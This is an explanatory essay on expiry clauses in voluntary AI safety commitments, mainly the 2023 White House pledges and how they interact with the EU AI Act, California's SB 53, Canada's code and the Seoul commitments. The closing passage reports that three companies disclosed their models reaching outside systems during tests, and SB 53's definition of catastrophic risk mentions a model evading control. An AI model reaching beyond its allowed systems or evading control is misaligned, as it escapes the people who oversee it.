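# Sunset clauses in AI governance: voluntary commitments that expire when legislation passes

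## What it means for a commitment to expire when a law passes

In July 2023, seven AI companies gave the White House a list of safety promises that they intended to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This wording appears in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) and again in its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version from that September, when eight more companies joined. The wording is a conditional expiry clause, a provision that ends a commitment or an order when a stated event occurs, in this case a law coming into force.

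Such clauses belong to measures meant as stopgaps. The United States had no general federal law on AI safety in 2023, and officials meant the companies' voluntary commitments to cover the time until it had one. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action". Fortune (2023) also reported that the commitments would come first, followed by a longer push to get Congress to legislate.

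### Promises, orders, regulations and statutes

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. The company writes it, alone or in talks with a government, and can drop it. No agency is responsible for enforcing it. A company that breaks its promise may still violate general laws, such as those against deceiving consumers, but a regulator would then be punishing the deception, not the broken promise itself.

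An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. The president enforces it by directing the agencies. That president or any later one can revoke it, Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that used delegated power, and courts can rule it unlawful. Opponents often sue the officials who carry out an order, because the Administrative Procedure Act does not let courts review the president's own acts directly. Presidents can reverse the same policy repeatedly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of one that new presidents reversed in 1993, 2001 and 2009.

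A regulation is a binding rule, usually one that an agency issues and enforces under a power Congress has given it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments (typically for at least 30 days), respond to them, publish the final rule, and then in most cases wait at least another 30 days before the rule takes effect. Repeal follows the same steps, so a new administration cannot undo a regulation just by signing a document, as it can an executive order. Congress can overturn a regulation, and a court can strike one down if the agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its authority.

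A statute is a law passed by a legislature. At the federal level, both houses of Congress must agree on the text, and then the president must sign it or Congress must override the veto. Only another statute can repeal a statute, although courts can refuse to apply one that conflicts with the Constitution. Agencies and prosecutors enforce statutes, and so do private plaintiffs where the statute lets them sue.

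An expiry clause like the one in the White House commitments therefore moves a subject from the weakest of these instruments to one of the strongest. This often happens in two stages, because many statutes have little effect until an agency writes regulations under them.

### A date or an event

Most writing on sunset clauses concerns a different device, the fixed-date sunset, which ends a measure on a set day unless somebody renews it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Jacob Gersen (2007) describes these laws as differing from permanent ones only in their default, which is to lapse unless the legislature renews them rather than to continue until it repeals them. The default matters a great deal because it is hard to get anything through a legislature.

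A fixed date can arrive too early. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when its supporters could not win the vote a second time. *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (Ranchordás, 2015) gives a clearer example, because nobody wanted the result. American tax credits for renewable energy ran for three years at a time, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, so doubt about renewal slowed the investment the credits were meant to encourage. Whether lawmakers renew a temporary measure may have little to do with how well it worked. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) argues that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that returns if the measure lapses.

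A commitment that expires when a law passes, rather than on a fixed date, can't expire before the law exists, but it can fail in two other ways. The law may never pass, leaving the commitment formally in effect for years after anyone has looked at it. The commitment may also end when a weak law passes, even though that law requires less than the company had promised.

Arithmetic from Gersen helps show how uncertain the life of a conditional measure is. Suppose a rule yields a benefit *v* every year, and people multiply the value of a benefit by δ, a number below 1, for each year it is delayed. A permanent rule is then worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v* and so on, or *v*/(1 − δ) in total. With a fixed-date sunset, the sum stops after a known number of terms. The sum can be extended to a conditional clause by assuming that a replacement law has the same chance *p* of arriving each year; the total is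 then *v*/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)). With δ at 0.95, a three-year measure is worth about 2.9*v* and a permanent one 20*v*. The conditional measure is worth about 6.9*v* if the yearly chance of a law is one in ten, and about 14.5*v* if it is one in fifty. These figures assume that the company keeps its word in the meantime. They also treat *p* as outside the company's influence, although a company that has made such a promise can lobby over how soon the law comes and what is in it.

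"Sunset" is a loose term for the AI clauses, which expire when a law passes. Ranchordás, in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), ties the term to expiry "after a fixed period". The AI clauses more closely resemble what she calls a sunrise clause, under which a rule takes effect only after a set date and once certain conditions hold, such as general compliance with a safety standard. A conditional expiry clause does the reverse, ending a measure when a specified event occurs.

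### What temporary law is for

The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in 1969, and in the 1970s the reform group Common Cause took up the idea and renamed it "sunset". In Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982), the term means periodic review of state agencies under threat of automatic termination. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to McMurtry's *Federal Sunset Proposals* (2002). In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill to review most federal programs at least once every ten years, but no general federal version became law. By 1990 twelve of the 36 states had abandoned the practice, citing the cost of the reviews, lobbying by interested groups and the small number of agencies that actually closed. Texas, however, abolished 44 agencies between 1978 and 2001. Lowi later complained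 that the reformers had kept the time limits but dropped his main purpose, which was to make legislators redraft vague statutes in the light of ten years' use.

Gersen's article places this episode in a much longer history. Colonial legislatures had committees to report on temporary laws due for renewal, and the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit by arguing that it would force Congress to debate the army again, in public, at least every two years. Gersen draws three practical uses for temporary law from this record: it can fill a gap while the legislature works on something permanent, match a problem that is itself temporary, or serve as an experiment. He thinks it suits newly recognized risks especially well, because early decisions about them are likely to be wrong, public alarm may fade, and companies that know more than legislators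 have a reason to be honest if they must ask again. But he expects that politics is usually the stronger motive for passing temporary laws.

Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to new technology. The experimental regulations she describes last for a limited time, cover a limited group or territory, and end in an evaluation. One of her examples is close to the AI clauses: in 2014 Virginia reached a temporary agreement that let the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft operate while the state gathered data and worked on legislation. But Uber and Lyft had less bargaining power than AI companies did in 2023, because they needed the state's permission to carry passengers, while AI companies could release a model without anyone's approval.

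Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, denies that sunset provisions tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), a British body that supports parliaments, warns that these clauses are often ambiguous, that the promised review can be perfunctory, and that legislators may accept the original measure without scrutiny because they expect someone to check it later.

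The AI clauses fit the first of Gersen's uses, the stopgap, but it is less clear that they share the other advantages. Hamilton's argument and most of Gersen's depend on a deadline that forces people to reconsider the measure, and a conditional clause has no deadline. If Congress does nothing, nobody, including the companies, has to reopen the question. So even a reader who agrees with Gersen over Kysar has reason to doubt that Gersen's case for temporary law applies to these clauses.

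### The five parts of a clause

Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models, makes this promise:

> Until a federal law covering substantially the same ground takes effect, we will have outside experts test each new model for dangerous abilities before release, and we will publish what they find.

The promise is invented, but it resembles the first of the 2023 commitments, which covers red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults). Its expiry depends on five things, and the wording specifies only some of them.

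**The trigger** is the event that ends the measure. Here it is a federal law taking effect, so a California statute would not count, nor would a bill that had passed both houses but had not been signed. The exact date can still be disputed. Congress might pass a testing law in March that applies from the following January, and the agency in charge might need two more years to issue regulations specifying which tests count. If the company stops keeping its promise in January, there will be a gap before a working rule replaces it. Small changes of wording move the date. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the White House promises as lasting until matching regulations "are implemented", which need not be the day they come into force.

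**The scope test** decides whether the new law covers enough of the old promise to replace it. Suppose the statute requires developers to run their own tests and send the results to an agency in confidence. The law covers the same subject as the promise, pre-release testing for dangerous abilities, but drops the outside experts and publication. Whether that is substantially the same ground depends on the test. The promise would end under a test that compares subjects, but survive under one that requires the law to protect the public at least as well.

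The invented promise doesn't say who decides whether the trigger and the scope test are met. In practice the company decides, since it either goes on testing or stops. Lawmakers have handled this problem better. Ranchordás cites the Supreme Court's *Brig Aurora* case of 1813 as an early example of law that depends on an event. Congress had provided that trade restrictions would revive against Britain if France alone stopped interfering with American shipping, or against France if Britain alone did. It left the finding to the president, who had to announce it by proclamation, so merchants knew who would make the finding and where to look for it.

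A new law may end the whole commitment or only the part it covers. If the statute covers testing but not publication, the commitment's text supports two readings. The developer could read "until" as applying to the entire sentence and stop publishing as well. A critic could answer that the developer made two promises and Congress has replaced only one.

**What survives** is any duty the company still owes after expiry. When the law takes effect, outside experts may be halfway through testing a model, or may have finished a report that the company has not yet published. A savings clause, which keeps existing duties or rights alive after the measure that created them has ended, would cover both cases. The federal Bankruptcy Act of 1800, which Gersen quotes, was to last about five years but allowed proceedings that had already begun to continue to completion. *The Sunset Process*, from the Colorado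 Office of Legislative Legal Services, describes a one-year wind-up of an agency's regulatory work if the legislature fails to renew it. The invented promise has neither arrangement, so the developer could withhold the finished report.

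## The expiry sentence in the 2023 White House commitments

The expiry sentence in the White House commitments is looser than the invented one because it does not specify whose law would end the promise. Sixteen companies have signed the commitments. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the government's fact sheet in an online archive of AI policy, lists the seven that signed on July 21, 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On September 12, the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching Apple Intelligence, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

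The companies made eight commitments:

1. Red-team new models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for misuse, harm to society and dangers to national security such as help with biological weapons.
2. Share information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and join a forum for doing so.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, against theft by outsiders and insiders.
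4. Offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who find flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or records of origin so that people can tell when sound or images come from AI.
6. Publish reports on each major new model's capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and effects on fairness and bias.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
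8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and support education about AI.

Many of the commitments are vague. The law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) that the red-teaming commitment names no common set of tests, the watermarking commitment sets no precise standard, and the reporting commitment doesn't say how often or in how much detail companies must report. This also makes it harder to judge whether a commitment has expired, because anyone comparing it with a new law must first work out what the company promised.

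### Two versions of the commitments

Under the White House text of July 2023, companies "intend" the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The September text has the same expiry sentence, word for word.

The September version changed the text around the expiry sentence. In July, the commitments that mention particular models (red-teaming, weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports) applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In September, they applied to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Several of the new signatories were far from the industry frontier and would have promised very little under the July wording. The September version also includes a statement that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Red-teaming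 and information sharing are subject to privacy law and existing contracts, and testers are to consider the listed dangers only where they are relevant to the model.

The same expiry sentence therefore governs two somewhat different sets of promises. If Congress passed a testing law for only the very largest models, the law might cover nearly every model that the July companies had promised to test but few of those that the September companies had. The sentence would still apply to both groups in the same way, because expiry depends on whether the law covers the same issues, not the same models.

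### A statement of intent

The document uses the weaker verb "intend" only for how long the commitments will last. Elsewhere, companies "commit to" red-teaming, "agree to" develop watermarks and "pledge to" work with standards bodies. A company that dropped its commitments early would be changing a stated plan for how long to keep them, which is easier to defend than breaking a promise to keep them for that long.

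The word also makes the end of the period less definite. The sentence says the companies intend to continue until the regulations arrive. It doesn't say they will stop then, though most readers will infer that, so a company that carried on afterwards would not contradict it. The sentence works better as a minimum term than as an automatic end, although a company that wanted to drop its commitments would be unlikely to read it that way.

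### Whose regulations count

A strict reader could take "regulations" to mean only agency rules, not statutes. The sentence before the expiry sentence describes the commitments as consistent with "existing laws and regulations", so this reader could argue that the drafters knew the difference. On this reading, a statute would not end the commitments until an agency had written rules under it.

The argument is weak. The preamble to the July text calls the commitments a first step toward binding obligations and says that "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement" must follow. WilmerHale quotes Jeff Zients, then the White House chief of staff, saying that the administration would ask Congress for authority "to hardwire these actions so they're enduring". A statute that spelled out the testing duties itself would make them at least as enduring as an agency rule would. It would be odd if the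 commitments stayed in effect after such a statute passed because no agency needed to add rules.

It is harder to settle whether state or foreign law counts, because the text says neither "federal" nor "American". The case for counting only federal law rests mostly on context. The White House published the document, promised to pursue bipartisan legislation at home, and mentioned other countries in connection with an international code of conduct, not their own statutes. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, a law firm's note from the time, takes this view without arguing for it. After paraphrasing the expiry sentence, it says that when "federal regulators" will act is an open question. It also mentions the European Union's draft AI Act and China's new rules on generative AI, but doesn't suggest that either could end the commitments.

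Some of the surrounding material suggests that a foreign law could also end a commitment, though it does not show that anyone expected one to release an American company from a promise made at the White House. The administration had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments, and OpenAI published the text in *Moving AI governance forward*, which presents them as a step for governance "both in the US and around the world". The Chinese rules, which required providers to label some AI-generated content, took effect in August 2023, less than a month after the first companies signed. If any country's law could end a commitment, the watermarking promise was already in doubt when eight more companies made it in September, but there is no sign that anybody thought so.

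Executive orders raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues class both President Biden's October 2023 order on AI and the EU's AI Act as mandatory measures, and the order did require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. If that requirement counted as a regulation, part of the red-teaming commitment could have ended when it took effect. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and nothing in the expiry sentence would then have revived the commitment. Wang and colleagues assume that the commitments outlasted the order, which is also the more natural reading.

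### Comparing issues, not strictness

The phrase "substantially the same issues" tests only whether a law covers the same subjects as the commitments, so even an undemanding law could end a detailed promise. Drafters can easily require a comparison of strictness as well. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, accepts a federal substitute for its incident-reporting rules only if the federal standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" its own.

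The answer also depends on how finely a reader divides the issues. The document groups eight commitments under three principles (safety, security and trust), and each commitment contains several distinct promises. Wang and colleagues used 30 indicators to score the companies' conduct, with two to seven for each commitment. Commitment three, on protecting model weights, has three indicators: general cybersecurity, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can reach the weights. A law that required only general cybersecurity for AI models would clearly deal with "security", and probably with commitment three as a whole, but it would match only one of the three indicators.

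"Substantially" presumably allows for some mismatch, but the text doesn't specify how much. Wang and colleagues drop the word in their summary, writing that the commitments last until regulations cover "the same issues". That wording would make the test harder to pass.

### When a law comes into force

Lawyers writing in July 2023 disagreed even about when the commitments would expire. Morrison Foerster wrote that the commitments last until matching regulations "are enacted", while Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that they last until the regulations "are implemented". The official wording, "come into force", normally refers to a point between the two. WilmerHale's note covers all eight commitments but omits the expiry sentence. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary by Ee and O'Brien for the research group GovAI, also omits it, even though the commentary discusses whether the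 commitments will help or hinder regulation. None of these writers seems to have expected that the sentence would soon need careful reading.

According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. If state law counts, Morrison Foerster's wording would end a matching commitment about three months earlier than the official wording. Passage by the legislature would be an even worse trigger. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, so a commitment that expired on passage would have ended even though the bill never became law.

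The European dates are further apart. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but almost none of its duties applied then. Duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which is when the Act goes fully into effect, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. The EU calls the Act a "regulation", so a reader who took the White House sentence literally could put the trigger in August 2024, a year before these developers had to do anything. A sensible reader would instead choose the day the relevant duties began to bind the company, as the rest of this section does.

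### Who decides, and what ends

Like the invented promise, the document doesn't specify who declares that the trigger has been met, so each signatory presumably decides for itself. The sixteen companies could reach different conclusions, and none would have to announce its own. The text allows individual companies to make additional commitments, but it has no matching provision for withdrawing from some commitments.

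It is also unclear whether the eight commitments end one at a time or as a set. Treating them as a set can produce strange results. If legislation must cover every subject, all eight would remain in effect indefinitely, because no legislature is likely to order companies to work on climate change and cancer. If a law covering most of the subjects is enough, the bounties and the research on bias would lapse with the rest, even though no law required either.

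The wording of the expiry sentence ("these voluntary commitments", "the same issues") could mean that the commitments end all together or one at a time. Ending them one at a time makes more sense, because they are separate promises on different subjects, and a law on one gives no reason to drop the others.

### The commitments against two laws

Two laws now bind at least some of the signatories on some of these subjects, so the expiry sentence can be tested against real cases.

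The first is the part of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Its strictest requirements apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to have. Under Article 55, developers of those models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework*, a commentary on the company's policy, lists much the same duties. Article 53 also requires documentation for general-purpose models more widely.

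The second law is SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its requirements apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report with each new frontier model. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a material and foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading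 control.

In the table, "yes" means the law imposes a duty on the main subject of the commitment, and "partly" means the law covers only part of that subject. The last column is based on the assumptions that any binding law counts, wherever it comes from, and that commitments end one at a time.

| Commitment | EU rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | Status if any binding law counts |
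|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Yes: evaluation and adversarial testing | Partly: catastrophic risks only | Expired |
| 2. Information sharing | Partly: incident reports to regulators | Partly: incident reports to a state agency | Expired in part; sharing between companies continues |
| 3. Weight security | Yes: cybersecurity for model and infrastructure | Yes: published practices for securing unreleased weights | Expired |
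| 4. Bounties for flaws | No | No | In effect |
| 5. Marking AI content | No, though another part of the Act does | No | Expired, through that other part |
| 6. Public reports | Partly: documents for regulators and business customers | Partly: public reports on uses and catastrophic risks | Expired in part; reports on fairness and bias continue |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Partly: some risks to assess and reduce, no duty to do research | No | Expired in part at most |
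| 8. AI for public problems | No | No | In effect |

Several of these answers are open to argument. Red-teaming gets a "yes" under EU law because adversarial testing is the same issue, although Article 55 does not require the outside experts that the companies promised. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties and to state in each model's report how far they were involved. But these requirements cover only catastrophic risks, whereas the White House commitment also covers testing for bias and discrimination.

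SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This covers some of the information that companies promised to share with governments. Neither law requires them to share information with competitors, which was the purpose of the forum they promised to join.

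SB 53 does not cover the commitment to offer bounties, although it lets members of the public report incidents to the same state office. Most of the events the law defines as critical safety incidents involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, so an outside researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards would usually have nothing to report. The law also offers no reward for reporting.

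Whether the fifth commitment, on watermarking, still applies depends on which parts of the AI Act count. The chapter on general-purpose models doesn't require watermarking, but Article 50, in a separate chapter, requires providers of systems that generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. That duty began to apply to new systems in August 2026. If any binding rule can end a commitment, Article 50 has to be included. Without it, the fifth commitment would remain in full effect.

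The sixth commitment, on public reporting, is the hardest to judge. EU law requires developers to document a model's capabilities and limitations, but the documents go to regulators on request and to businesses that build on the model. The public gets a summary of the training data. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports that give the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could argue that the two laws together cover substantially everything in the commitment, but a critic could point out that neither requires it to publish anything about fairness and bias, which the commitment names.

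SB 53 has only a weak counterpart to the eighth commitment. It sets up a state consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but doesn't require any company to work on cancer or the climate.

#### The narrow reading

If only US federal rules count, none of the eight commitments has expired, because there are no federal rules to compare them with. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom, on signing the bill, referring to "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". A year later Congress was still considering bills, and *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens across the two chambers. In December 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still treated a federal standard as something the new Congress might bring. On this reading, commitments meant as a stopgap have been in effect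 for well over three years.

#### The broad reading

If any binding law can trigger the expiry, the commitments on red-teaming and weight security expired in August 2025, when the EU duties began, and the one on watermarking expired a year later. On the same reading, those on information sharing, public reports and research on societal risks have expired in part, and the other two have not expired.

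Some readers might count state law but not foreign law, which leaves only SB 53. On that reading, only the commitment on weight security has fully expired, as of January 1, 2026. The commitments on red-teaming, information sharing and public reports have expired in part, and the other four remain in force.

The broad reading is much less predictable if the commitments are treated as a single set. The two laws, together with Article 50, cover at least part of six of the eight commitments. A company that wanted to end all eight could call that coverage substantial. Its critics could answer that only three are fully covered, so all eight remain in effect.

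Another problem with the broad reading is that a company's promise could expire even if the new regulations don't bind that company, because the sentence requires only that they cover the same issues. Wang and colleagues observe that some signatories largely do not develop models of their own. A signatory that has never trained a model above California's threshold has no obligations under the frontier provisions of SB 53, yet on a literal reading SB 53 could still end its promise to protect model weights. EU law raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, since it protects people in Europe and applies to what companies offer there. An American company could satisfy it by keeping a model off the European market, and would then be bound by neither the law nor the promise.

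For these reasons, and because of where and how the document was published, the narrow reading is better, with "regulations" taken to include federal statutes. But the text does not rule out the broad reading, and a company could make respectable arguments for it.

### What the companies have said since

No signatory appears to have announced that the trigger has been met for any of the commitments. Anthropic's position is the best documented. Anthropic (2024) listed the White House commitments among eight sets of voluntary promises on its website. In early 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that they had been removed. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) quotes co-founder Jack Clark's reply that the removal was not "a change in substance" and that "we continue to follow the White House Voluntary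 Commitments".

When Clark replied in March 2025, the EU's AI Act had been in force for seven months, so Anthropic evidently did not think that its entry into force alone had ended the commitments. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models would not apply for another five months, and SB 53 was not yet law, so his reply doesn't show whether either of them later ended the commitments.

OpenAI has said less publicly. Its 2023 post reproduces the July text, including the expiry sentence. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), prepared for a summit in Paris that February, reports on the promises the company made at earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul.

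By July 2026 both the European duties and SB 53 were in effect, and Anthropic (2026) kept its legal duties and voluntary policy in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, sets out how it complies with SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan from 2023 for handling catastrophic risks, continues alongside the framework and may go further than the law. So at least one signatory does not assume that a voluntary safety policy must end once a law covers the same subject. But the Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own document and deals with catastrophic risks, so its continuation is little evidence of what the company thinks it must still do on matters such as watermarking or research into bias.

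## How other voluntary AI agreements hand over to law

Only one of five comparable arrangements made since July 2023 has an explicit expiry clause. That clause is in a statute, the EU's AI Act, and it ends one way of showing compliance while the legal duties continue. The other four are promises that refer to a coming law, express hope for one or don't mention one.

### Canada's code and the bill that died

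On September 27, 2023, two weeks after the second group of companies signed the White House commitments, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code for companies that build or run generative AI systems. It took effect immediately (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct*, 2023). In *Canada releases voluntary generative AI Code*, Clodman (2023) described the code to members of the Canadian Marketing Association as "a bridge" to government action.

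Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) commits signatories to measures that firms should apply "in advance of binding regulation pursuant to the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act" (AIDA), which the government had introduced in 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The phrase shows why Canada wanted a code, but the code doesn't say that signatories are released once the regulations take effect.

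If a company read the phrase as a time limit, it would have known which event would end its commitments. The phrase names one country's statute, AIDA, so it leaves little room for the dispute over state and foreign law that the White House wording allows. It also refers to regulation under the Act, so passage of the bill would not have been enough. The government expected the first regulations to take about two years after passage, and said that AIDA would come into force no sooner than 2025.

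The code has no scope test, and one would have been hard to apply. The code asks all developers to assess risks and red-team their systems. Developers of systems open to the public should also have third parties audit them before release, and provide a free way to detect their output, such as a watermark. But the government drafted AIDA before ChatGPT existed, and the original bill regulated "high-impact" systems, leaving much of the detail to later regulations. In late 2023, Champagne proposed adding general-purpose systems. It is unclear how much of the code the final rules would have covered.

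C-27, which would have brought in the rules, passed its second reading in the House of Commons in April 2023 and then stalled in committee. On January 6, 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and at his request the Governor General prorogued Parliament. This ended the session and all unfinished bills, including C-27. MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, a law firm's guide, notes that a new Parliament would have to start again with a new bill.

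The code continued, and in March 2025 Champagne announced six more signatories and a guide to help managers apply it, according to the National Law Review. AI Governance Tracker's *Voluntary Code of Conduct*, an online timeline, records 51 signatories by that month, up from 14 in autumn 2023. The OECD (2026) database of AI policies still describes the code in the present tense, in an entry updated in July 2026.

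The code had no expiry clause, so its signatories' promises stayed in place when the bill died. If the drafters had made the code last until regulations under AIDA came into force, its expiry would have depended on an event that could no longer happen. A company could then have argued that the code had lost its purpose and lapsed, while a critic could have argued that it now lasted forever. The six organizations that joined in March 2025 did so when the bill was no longer before Parliament, although the code was meant as a stopgap until it became law.

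### The EU AI Pact

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Pact to get companies to prepare early for their duties under the AI Act. On September 25, 2024, when the Act was already in force, more than a hundred companies signed the Pact's pledges, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each agreed to adopt a strategy for governing AI and working toward compliance, identify which of its systems the Act was likely to treat as high-risk, and promote knowledge of AI among its staff. Companies could add further pledges, such as labeling deepfakes.

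The pledges in the EU AI Pact have no expiry clause, but a pledge to prepare for a legal duty loses its purpose once the duty begins. For the pledge on staff knowledge, this happened little more than four months after the first companies signed. From February 2, 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission keeps the Pact open to new signatories until the Act fully applies. Because the Commission based the pledges on the Act, there is little need to test whether the law covers the same ground.

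European lawmakers can postpone the dates in the timetable, as the Commission asked them to do in November 2025 for the duties on high-risk systems. A postponement prolongs the period in which a company in the Pact has promised only to prepare. This is still a much smaller risk than the one Canada took, because the company knows what the law will require of it and only a new vote by European lawmakers could remove those duties.

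### From a code of practice to a technical standard

The AI Act also contains a handover. Its duties on developers of general-purpose models are broad. Article 55, for instance, doesn't specify how to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act provides for two kinds of document to fill in the detail, a code of practice and a harmonised standard. Independent experts drafted the code under the Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies and others. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

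Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". This is a conditional expiry clause like the White House one, except that a legislature wrote it and the replacement is a standard. Following the standard also gives a company more legal protection than following the code, because regulators must presume that the company complies with its duties, as far as the standard covers them, unless they can show otherwise. A company that follows neither document must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

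The trigger is slightly unclear because a standards body publishes a standard before the Commission may cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, a standard brings the presumption of compliance only once the Commission has cited it. The Act's preamble adds another step, in which the AI Office assesses whether the standard is suitable. The sensible date for the handover is the end of this process, since a developer would otherwise lose the code before it could safely use the standard. On that reading, the Commission and its AI Office decide when the handover happens, which is much better than leaving sixteen companies to decide separately.

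The clause also leaves unclear whether reliance on the code ends all at once or one duty at a time. It refers to "a" harmonised standard, so a literal reader could argue that a narrow standard on documentation would end reliance on the code for everything, including risk assessment. But it makes more sense for reliance to end only for the duties a standard covers, because the presumption of conformity is limited in the same way.

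The biggest difference from the White House commitments is that the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act bind a developer before, during and after the handover. When the Commission published the code of practice in July 2025, Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the duties still apply to both.

Lateness therefore matters less, because a company that ignores the code is still answerable to a regulator. Article 56 required the code by May 2, 2025, but it appeared on July 10, about three weeks before the duties began. If there had been no adequate code by August, Article 56 would have let the Commission issue common rules instead. The code may have to serve for years, since no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed when the duties began, and the standards bodies had already missed an April 2025 deadline for their first set,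 on high-risk systems.

### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so.

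The Seoul text sets a deadline for starting, but it has no expiry clause and does not mention a future statute or regulation that would take over from it. The closest it comes is a sentence allowing companies to change their approaches as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. This lets a company change how it meets a commitment, but not drop the commitment.

The lack of an expiry clause in the Seoul commitments also affects the White House commitments. The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that covers all eight White House subjects in the same order and largely in the same words, from internal and external red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. Nine of the sixteen companies had already signed at the White House. Even if a new law released them from the 2023 commitments, they would still be committed to much the same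 things under the 2024 ones. The overlap isn't complete. For example, the Seoul list covers red-teaming only for severe and novel threats, so the commitment to test for ordinary bias would end.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The most recent of the five arrangements mentions legislation but does not state that legislation will replace it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

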